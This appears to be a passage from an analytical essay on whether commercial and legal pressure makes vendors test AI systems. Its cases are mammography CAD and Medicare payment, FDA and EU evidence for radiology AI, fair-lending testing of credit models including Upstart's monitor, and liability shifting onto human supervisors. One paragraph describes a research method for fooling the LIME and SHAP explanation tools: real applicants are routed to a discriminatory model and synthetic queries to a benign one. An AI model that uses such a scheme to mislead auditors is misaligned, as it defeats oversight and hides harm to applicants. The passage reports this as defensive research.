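Anyone can count Waymo's reported crashes, but the mistakes of a program that reads scans are much harder to see. If the program and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the scan is treated as normal until the patient falls ill. To learn whether such a program helps patients, someone has to compare many patients whose doctors used it with many whose doctors did not. These studies are a form of safety work because they let outsiders judge the product, and large ones are expensive. If premise 2 holds in medicine, vendors should be paying for them.

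### Computer-aided detection in mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. It was the first widely sold program for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. CAD software marks suspicious areas, and a radiologist decides whether each mark needs following up. Hardly anyone used CAD for the first three years, and in 2001 radiologists still used it to read fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms.

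In December 2000 Congress passed a law under which Medicare would pay an extra $15 for each mammogram analysed this way. According to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, ImageChecker was then the only approved CAD product for breast imaging. The American College of Radiology complained that the law served vendors more than patients, and that it favoured technology nobody had shown to find more cancers. R2 had lobbied for the payment. "Reimbursement was a major plan of their marketing," the physician Joshua Fenton said in MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?*

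By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered. DOTmed's *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* reports Fenton's estimate that a practice recovered the purchase price after about 5,000 mammograms. It also warns that the timing shows only a correlation, and that growing awareness or better evidence could also have persuaded radiologists. Some small early studies were encouraging, but the software had been on sale for years with little uptake before Medicare increased its payments, so the higher payments are the more likely explanation.

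NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises the first large study of how CAD performed in ordinary practice, led by Fenton. The researchers analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. With CAD, radiologists called back 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had biopsies, but early detection did not clearly improve. The researchers estimated that for every extra cancer CAD helped to find, 156 women had unnecessary callbacks and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

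These radiologists were new to CAD and many of the mammograms were on film, so a defender of the software could reasonably have expected better results later. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results did not change when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software.

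Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, the detection rate was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the comparison covers only a subgroup, but they mention a plausible cause. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

A British trial is harder to reconcile with these findings. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women in which one radiologist with CAD detected cancer at nearly the same rate as two without it. Two readers normally find more cancers than one, so CAD seems to have helped. It may have worked better in an organised trial than in ordinary American practices, where regulators and insurers need to know how it performs.

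The National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, paid for both American studies. Another federal agency and the American Cancer Society helped fund the earlier one. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD was costing American patients and insurers more than $400 million a year.

### Why payment removed the reason for proof

Suppose, with invented figures, that insurance coverage is worth $100 million to a vendor, and that a trial costs $10 million and has a 60% chance of showing a benefit. If insurers will pay only after a good result, the trial has an expected gain of $50 million. If they already pay, the vendor still spends $10 million on the trial, but a good result adds little and a bad one might lead insurers to stop paying. In the terms of premise 2, deployment is no longer stalled, so the loss *D* that safety work could prevent has fallen to almost nothing.

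By 2008, CAD vendors had little need for a trial to persuade doubtful doctors or beat a competitor. Most radiologists whose patients were on Medicare were already using CAD, and R2's competitors had no more reason to run trials than R2 did.

Bad results did not quickly end the payments either. Eight years after the first study, in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton was still asking Congress to end coverage and to withhold money from new medical technologies until large studies had shown that they work. Providers could bill separately for CAD until 2017, when the add-on codes were removed, according to AuntMinnie's *How will 2017 coding changes affect radiology?*

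After 2009, CT scanner manufacturers had hospital customers who wanted less radiation and could read the dose on the machine. By contrast, a radiologist cannot tell from a few hundred mammograms whether computer-aided detection (CAD) finds more cancers. Screening typically finds about four or five cancers per thousand women, and even a useful program would add only about one per thousand. Lehman and colleagues estimated that the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

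### The evidence behind European products

The modern programs learn from examples and are much more capable than the CAD of 1998, but many also went on sale before anyone had published evidence that they worked. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed studies of 100 AI products with a CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the European Union. They found none for 64 of them. Most of the 100 had been on the market for little more than two years, so some of the missing studies may have been under way.

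The researchers sorted the 237 papers on the other 36 products by what each had tested. Their scale has six levels: whether the software works technically, how accurate it is on its own, whether it improves radiologists' diagnoses, whether it changes treatment, whether patients do better, and whether the benefits to society justify the cost. Only 18 products had evidence at the third level or above. Van Leeuwen and colleagues do not think every product needs to reach the highest level. If a program only takes a measurement that a radiologist would otherwise take by hand, showing that it is accurate may be enough, and a large clinical trial would mostly raise its price.

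An update by Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) covers products on sale in March 2023. In its column, the percentages of papers are out of 421 that were not in the earlier review.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products reviewed | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence at level three or above | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
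| Papers that followed new patients instead of using old records | 19% | 16% |

A paper counted as independent if the vendor neither helped fund it nor supplied an author. The small falls in the last two rows could be due to chance, but independence clearly did not improve while the number of papers grew fast.

Stricter law may explain part of the growth. Under the old European rules, a company could certify a product in the lowest risk class itself, and 32 of the 100 products in the first review were in that class. Similar products were sometimes in different classes, so one vendor might face an outside audit that its competitor avoided. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, requires clinical evidence for every product and monitoring after it goes on sale. The number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to four in 2022, which Antonissen and colleagues attribute partly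 to the new rules and partly to a crowded market in which investors had lost interest.

Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with published evidence rose from 39% to 81%. Studies of these products also had three more years to accumulate, so it is hard to say how much of the increase the law caused. The evidence companies submit to obtain a CE mark is not public, so doctors can't use it to compare products.

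### What FDA clearance requires

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means roughly that the device has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. The manufacturer has to do some testing, often on stored scans in the case of imaging software, but does not have to try the device on new patients or show that patients benefit from it.

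In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next when each is cleared because it resembles the one before. The process also weakens the incentive to run a trial, because a competitor can get clearance by showing that its product is similar, without paying for a trial.

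A stricter process might not have solved the problem. ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, but the studies of everyday practice found no benefit from CAD.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found reports of clinical studies for half of the AI devices on the FDA's list. For another quarter, the documents stated that no clinical studies had been done. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for 34 of 1,357 devices, including three of the 1,059 in radiology. That count is probably too low, because it includes only trials linked from the FDA's summary pages and would generally miss any that began after clearance.

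Two studies have examined whether untested devices fail more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices of all kinds to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

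Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing these companies to launch early. Alternatively, their products may be in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. The gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the product included hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. A link between lacking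 a clinical study and being recalled is therefore plausible but not well established. Recalls also reflect only the failures that someone noticed, so a program may miss cancers without ever appearing in the records.

Some vendors want to do less testing before launch. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, petitioned the FDA to let companies that already held a clearance launch certain new products without another review if they monitored them afterwards. The company argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that regulation is why AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products while trials that follow new patients were still scarce.

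In April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from its existing review. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after launch, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA's review still doesn't require a trial.

### The Swedish trial and a German comparison

The best evidence that AI can improve cancer screening comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram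 a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers screening had missed. Radiologists with AI had found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, or cancers diagnosed between screenings (82 compared with 93), but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The trial met that goal, because the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

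Interval cancers matter because a program can raise the detection rate by finding growths that would never have caused harm. In the Swedish trial, detection improved for invasive cancers, which can spread, but not for those still confined to where they began. This makes a real benefit more likely, though the trial did not measure deaths. The trial also tested only one program, in a country where two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist does, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

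The funders were the Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government, and none of them was a vendor. Sweden's health service had good reason to want an answer because breast radiologists are in short supply. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced their reading work by 44%. Many Swedish regions have begun to use it.

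A German study was more than four times as large but provides weaker evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used AI with 201,079 whose radiologists did not. The radiologists decided case by case whether to use it. Some used the AI viewer to read scans that the software had labelled normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, which shifted suspicious cases into the control group.

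Before any correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women when they used AI and 6.0 when they did not. After a statistical adjustment for the radiologists' habits, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7, an increase of 17.6%. More than half of the apparent gain depends on that adjustment. Most of the extra cancers were non-invasive, and some of these may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance.

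The paper's authors include staff of Vara, which makes the software. They disclosed the radiologists' behaviour in detail and published the data, so outsiders can check the adjustment. The study still has value despite the vendor's involvement, but random assignment would have avoided the need for that adjustment.

### Testing radiologists together with the software

Most published studies test how accurate an AI program is on its own, although hospitals nearly always use it with a radiologist as backup. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether accurate software makes radiologists more accurate. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from past cases. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history,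 or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards those predictions. Confident predictions improved their accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help.

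Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, though both were based on the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds and concludes from a shadow on the X-ray that there is a 70% chance of disease. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 70%. If the radiologist counts these as two independent findings, their estimate rises to about 84%, even though the AI's prediction added no new information.

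The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone. The Swedish trial took a partly similar approach, using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan, which may help explain why it succeeded where CAD had failed.

The experiment used old cases and an algorithm from 2019, and the radiologists had little time to learn when to trust it, so the result may not hold for a newer program that a department has used for years. Still, the result is a good reason to test radiologists and software together. A vendor can make its program much more accurate without helping patients, and testing the program alone would not show this. Foundations and a university funded the experiment.

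### How much vendors paid, and who made them

Across the two reviews of published evidence on European products, 354 of 658 papers (54%) had vendor funding or an author employed by a vendor. Vendors must have paid for a somewhat smaller share, because for some papers they only supplied an author. In the United States, industry sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, though nearly all of those trials were outside radiology.

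The vendors' contribution was less important than a count of papers suggests. Most papers test accuracy, which is relatively cheap to study with old scans. Public bodies and charities paid for the two large American studies of CAD and for the Swedish trial, the studies most likely to help a health service decide whether to buy.

Regulators were the main outside force that made vendors produce evidence. The FDA required tests of accuracy and similarity, and European law has required more since 2021. Hospitals could have insisted on trials before buying, but many did not even test the software on their own patients. Sweden's health service wanted better evidence and helped pay for it with public money, so its demand led to safety work without making the vendor fund it.

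Insurers had the most power to make vendors pay for trials. Van Leeuwen and colleagues expect that a vendor may need stronger evidence to get health insurance to cover its product. However, Abulibdeh and colleagues report that insurers in the United States pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, much as Medicare did with CAD. Lee and colleagues propose that clearances expire unless the manufacturer produces confirming data. Insurers could set the same condition for coverage, and a vendor that failed to run a trial would then lose sales.

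## Credit scoring and the demand for explanations and fairness

An American lender that refuses someone credit has to give reasons, whereas a hospital can use a program that reads scans without knowing how it reaches its answers. Few people choose a lender for its explanations or for how fairly it treats others, so most of the demand for explanations and fairness comes from the law. The federal government has withdrawn much of that demand since 2025, so we have a chance to see whether work on them continues now that there is less legal pressure.

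### What American lenders have to do

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected applicant to an *adverse action notice* with the specific main reasons for the refusal. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. A lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low, and the rule makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

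The Act also forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender commits *disparate treatment* if its model uses one of these characteristics or a close stand-in for it. *Disparate impact* requires no intent. The *Third Report of the Independent Monitor* (2022), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes the test in three steps: whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage; if so, whether it serves a legitimate business need; and if it does, whether a less discriminatory model would serve that need too.

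Banks have also had to satisfy their supervisors that their models work. Guidance issued in 2011 called for models to be checked by people who had not built them, and for the checks to continue once the models were in use.

### How software turns a score into reasons

With a traditional scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a low score by looking at where the applicant lost the most points. In a machine-learned model, the effect of one fact about the applicant may depend on all the others. Many explanation tools handle this with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

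Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender approves scores of 620 or more and an applicant scores 580. She uses 90% of her credit card limit and has had credit for one year. The lender compares her with a typical applicant, who uses 30% and has had credit for eight years. The software scores both of them, and then two imaginary people who each combine one fact from her with one from the typical applicant:

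| Card limit in use | Length of credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 years | 700 |
| 90% | 8 years | 660 |
| 30% | 1 year | 640 |
| 90% | 1 year | 580 |

We need to divide the 120 points between her card use and her short credit history. If we change card use first, the score falls by 40 points, and changing the history then lowers it by another 80. If we change the history first, each change lowers the score by 60. Each fact's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 50 points for card use and 70 for history. These add up to 120, and her short credit history is the main reason for the refusal.

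Now suppose the lender compares her with people who only just qualified. They use 40% of their limit, have had credit for two years and score 630. The model gives 600 to someone with her card use and their history, and 620 to someone with their card use and her history. By the same method, card use accounts for 35 of the 50 points between her score and theirs, and history for 15, so the main reason for her lower score is now her card use.

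Both answers are valid. The first explains why she scored worse than a typical applicant, and the second explains why she fell below the cutoff. The commentary on Regulation B allows either comparison for scorecards. But the choice may matter a lot to the applicant, because she could pay off a card in a few months but can only wait for a short history to grow. A real model uses dozens of facts, so the choice of comparison can determine whether a reason is one of the four she sees.

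### Explanations that hide discrimination

Twenty facts can be arranged in over two quintillion orders, so the software tries only a sample of combinations. SHAP is a popular tool for estimating Shapley values. LIME, its main rival, alters an applicant's details slightly and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the score. Both tools feed the model imaginary people, many of whom look unlike any real applicant. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest lender could exploit this.

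Slack and colleagues trained a program to tell the imaginary people from real applicants. It sent real applicants to a discriminatory model and imaginary ones to a harmless model, so the tools mostly explained the harmless one. In a test on German credit data, decisions about real applicants depended on sex, but the explanations tended to point to repayments relative to income. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at a defence.

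This laboratory demonstration shows that a plausible list of reasons is weak evidence that a model is fair, though it doesn't show that any lender has done the same. An examiner who compared the approval rates of men and women would have noticed the discrimination at once, regardless of the explanations.

### Simpler models and better tools

Another way to avoid misleading explanations is to use a model simple enough to read. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, released about 10,000 anonymised applications for loans against home equity and challenged researchers to predict who would fall behind on payments and explain the predictions. An IBM team won with a short set of if-then rules. A Duke University team received a special award for a model that resembled a scorecard and was about as accurate as more complex models.

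FICO had already condensed each credit report into 23 summary variables, which left complex models less room to outperform simple ones. The gap in accuracy could be larger with raw data. Still, the contest was an unusual case of a demand for explanations leading to research that anyone could use.

The demand also created a market for explanation software. In 2022 FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and researchers at Stanford published tests of tools from seven companies. Some tools reliably identified the facts behind a refusal, but no tool was best at everything. The researchers also found that automated searches for fairer models did much better than the traditional method of removing variables.

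### The search for less discriminatory models

A *less discriminatory alternative* is a model about as accurate as the lender's own that produces smaller gaps between groups. Lenders often measure these gaps with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If a lender approves 40% of white applicants and 34% of Black applicants, the ratio is 85%.

Machine learning makes less discriminatory models easier to find. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the only way to adjust a traditional model is to add or drop variables, whereas a more complex model offers many more ways. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a fairer model nearly always exists, because many models can predict almost equally well.

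For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and others about lenders' practices. Every interviewee from a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team. A lawyer at one such lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Lenders worried more about routine examinations by regulators than about lawsuits. One interviewee had seen no regular bias testing in insurance and thought insurers would not do it until they were required to.

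This is some of the most direct evidence from any of the three sectors that safety work was additional. But the researchers interviewed nobody from small lenders, and people who work in compliance may overrate its importance.

The quality of the work varied widely. One engineer's firm built many candidate models and looked for the fairest one that performed well enough. Most interviewees who described such a search relied mainly on dropping one variable at a time, which several of them considered useless for modern models. Another engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to show the regulator. One bank's lawyer said the bank often did no statistical testing if a model used ordinary credit data.

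Even after a thorough search, a lender's business staff could turn down the fairer model. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some lenders accept an alternative whose performance is within one or two percentage points of the original's. But Black and colleagues heard of modellers who rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. One interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse with age before they retrain it, so they can hardly claim that a smaller loss matters only when accepting it would reduce discrimination.

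The law also made it harder to correct models. Lenders feared that using data on race to do so would count as disparate treatment, so many kept such data from their model developers. One firm told developers whose model failed the test to change it but did not let them see the results.

### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, which has run an online lending platform since 2014, revealed the most about this process. Banks and investors fund the loans, and Upstart's model assesses applicants using their education as well as their credit history. In 2017 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, in effect promising not to pursue the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for using the model as described. Upstart received a second letter in 2020. In return, the CFPB required Upstart to test the model for adverse impact, report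 the results and research less discriminatory alternatives.

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this, but it switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income, with an adjustment that put minority-serving colleges level with the others on average. Senator Warren's office reviewed several lenders that used education data and found their fair lending programmes inconsistent and often inadequate.

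That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model as a monitor. Under the agreement, the monitor was to look for alternatives that would maintain the model's predictiveness (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

Relman Colfax's *Fourth and Final Report of the Independent Monitor* (2024) reports no evidence that any single variable acted as a stand-in for race or sex, though the monitor's method could not rule out that combinations of variables did. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below the 90% threshold at which the monitor looked for alternatives. A ratio below 90% is not in itself illegal, and the monitor had often seen similar ratios in other lenders' models.

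The search produced two alternatives of particular interest. Both would have approved more Black applicants, and Model 4 would have raised the ratio for every group to at least 90%. The table compares them with Upstart's own model:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

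The monitor thought Model 2 was probably viable, because the error of Upstart's model could easily vary by 10 points from one set of borrowers to another. Model 2 also predicted defaults just as well as Upstart's model, though Upstart's model predicts early repayment too, which reduces the interest investors earn. The profit figures were calculated as if Upstart's model were exactly right about every borrower, so they probably make the alternatives look worse than they are.

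In a separate experiment, the monitor trained two simplified models on older loans. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other's on loans from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The monitor treated this result cautiously, partly because some information from the later loans had leaked into the design of the fairer model.

Upstart replied that the two models should be compared directly. It had a point, because if two runners' times vary by ten seconds with the weather but one finishes five seconds behind the other in every race, that runner is slower. However, a real difference can still be too small to matter to a business. The monitor admitted that a court might side with Upstart.

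Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor asked the company to apply the method to later versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations, including searching for alternative models whenever a group's ratio fell below 90% and the gap was significant. Because of the cost, it planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 80%. But it did not accept the monitor's standard for choosing a fairer model. The monitor warned that if a lender rejects every alternative that is even slightly less accurate, an elaborate testing programme may become "window-dressing". Upstart published a joint statement acknowledging the impasse. It maintained that its own approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

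Upstart's reason for refusing is a problem for the optimistic argument. The company earns a fee when a borrower accepts a loan, so either alternative would have directly increased its revenue. But it depends on banks and investors for capital, and it said they were highly sensitive to accuracy. These customers' demand for reliability worked against the fairer model, and the applicants who stood to gain from that model had no comparable influence over Upstart.

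The no-action letter ended similarly. In June 2022 the CFPB terminated it at Upstart's request. The company gave up the letter's legal protection so it could add new variables without waiting for the agency to review them.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

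The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, and the bank assessed each of them separately. However, the department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs made it easier to appeal a decision, and Apple later let two people share an account.

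An accurate explanation on the first day might have prevented much of the anger. It would not have shown whether the card treated women fairly, because the reasons for one couple's results don't reveal the approval rates of thousands of applicants. The department could answer that question because it had the power to demand the data.

### Whether the work outlasted the rules

The federal retreat began in earnest in 2025. On 12 May the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Under the circular, lenders were not to use a model unless they could give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day, including a second circular on adverse action notices, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).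 Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit, because the duty is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself.

In April 2026 the bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), still recommends validation and monitoring, but says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. The bulletin also rescinds 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

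The largest change came five days later, when the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise it. The agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

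These changes do not settle what the law requires. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's new reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued over the rule on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule.

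Some states are also taking over fair-lending enforcement as the federal government retreats. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which the state had accused of failing to test its models for disparate impact. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to strengthen the state's enforcement.

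The clearest evidence of how lenders responded comes from special purpose credit programmes, which offered disadvantaged groups loans on better terms. Upstart had proposed one during its dispute with the monitor. The new rule forbids lenders to select people for these programmes by race or sex. Place (2026), in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*, found that some banks had dismantled their programmes before regulators issued guidance against such programmes in August. The banks were probably avoiding a new legal risk, so ending the programmes doesn't show that they also stopped testing their models.

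There is little evidence about the testing itself. Upstart says on its *Fair lending* page that it still tests for disparate outcomes, searches for less discriminatory models and shares the results with its lending partners. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the monitor's work ended in 2024. Supervisory examinations are confidential, so a bank could reduce its searches without the public finding out.

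The interviews give reason to expect testing to decline, since so many people named examinations as the reason for their work. The decline may be slow, because lenders already have the staff and software, and they still face state officials, private lawsuits and the possibility that a later administration will restore the rule. If testing survives, those legal risks will explain it at least as well as any commercial benefit.

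### Stronger rights to an explanation in Europe

In December 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice strengthened the demand for explanations in a ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that an agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The ruling brought SCHUFA under European data protection law's strict limits on such decisions. American fair lending laws apply to lenders but, as Black and colleagues point out, not to companies that only sell scores.

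A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must let a court or regulator decide how much to disclose. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. The applicant in the example above would be told that using 40% of her card limit would have brought her score to 620 and got her approved.

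The EU's AI Act goes further by classing the scoring of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which requires providers to manage risks, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027. European lenders and credit agencies already have to explain automated scores to people who ask, but the Act will not require them to look for bias until then.

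## Who was made to carry the liability

When a company sells a credit model to an American bank, the bank has to answer for credit refusals based on the model. If the bank accepts this, the company has less reason to improve the model. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument depends on such arrangements rarely being cheaper than improving the model. Developers have tried to shift liability by designing products that a person must supervise, writing contracts that make the customer pay, and relying on laws that hold others responsible.

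### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human supervisor of an automated system can shield the technology from blame. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the crew, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time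 to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not malfunctioned, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

Elish expected self-driving cars to produce more cases like this and discussed the death in Tempe. Within days of that crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez.

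The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before and passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, in a short letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

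Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. But the investigators also said that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention, and it already knew that some used their phones.

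Elish writes about blame, which is different from legal liability. Uber was not prosecuted, but it settled with the victim's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, and lost most of a year of road testing. Having an operator to blame was not enough to put its cars back on the road. Uber first changed the software and brought back the second operator, so this case is weak evidence against premise 3.

### Tesla and the attentive driver

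Tesla gained far more from keeping a human responsible. Engineers grade automated driving by how much the person has to do. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over, and at Level 4 nobody has to take over within the area the car was built for. S&P Global (2026) reports that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, and gives this as a reason carmakers have favoured advanced versions of Level 2.

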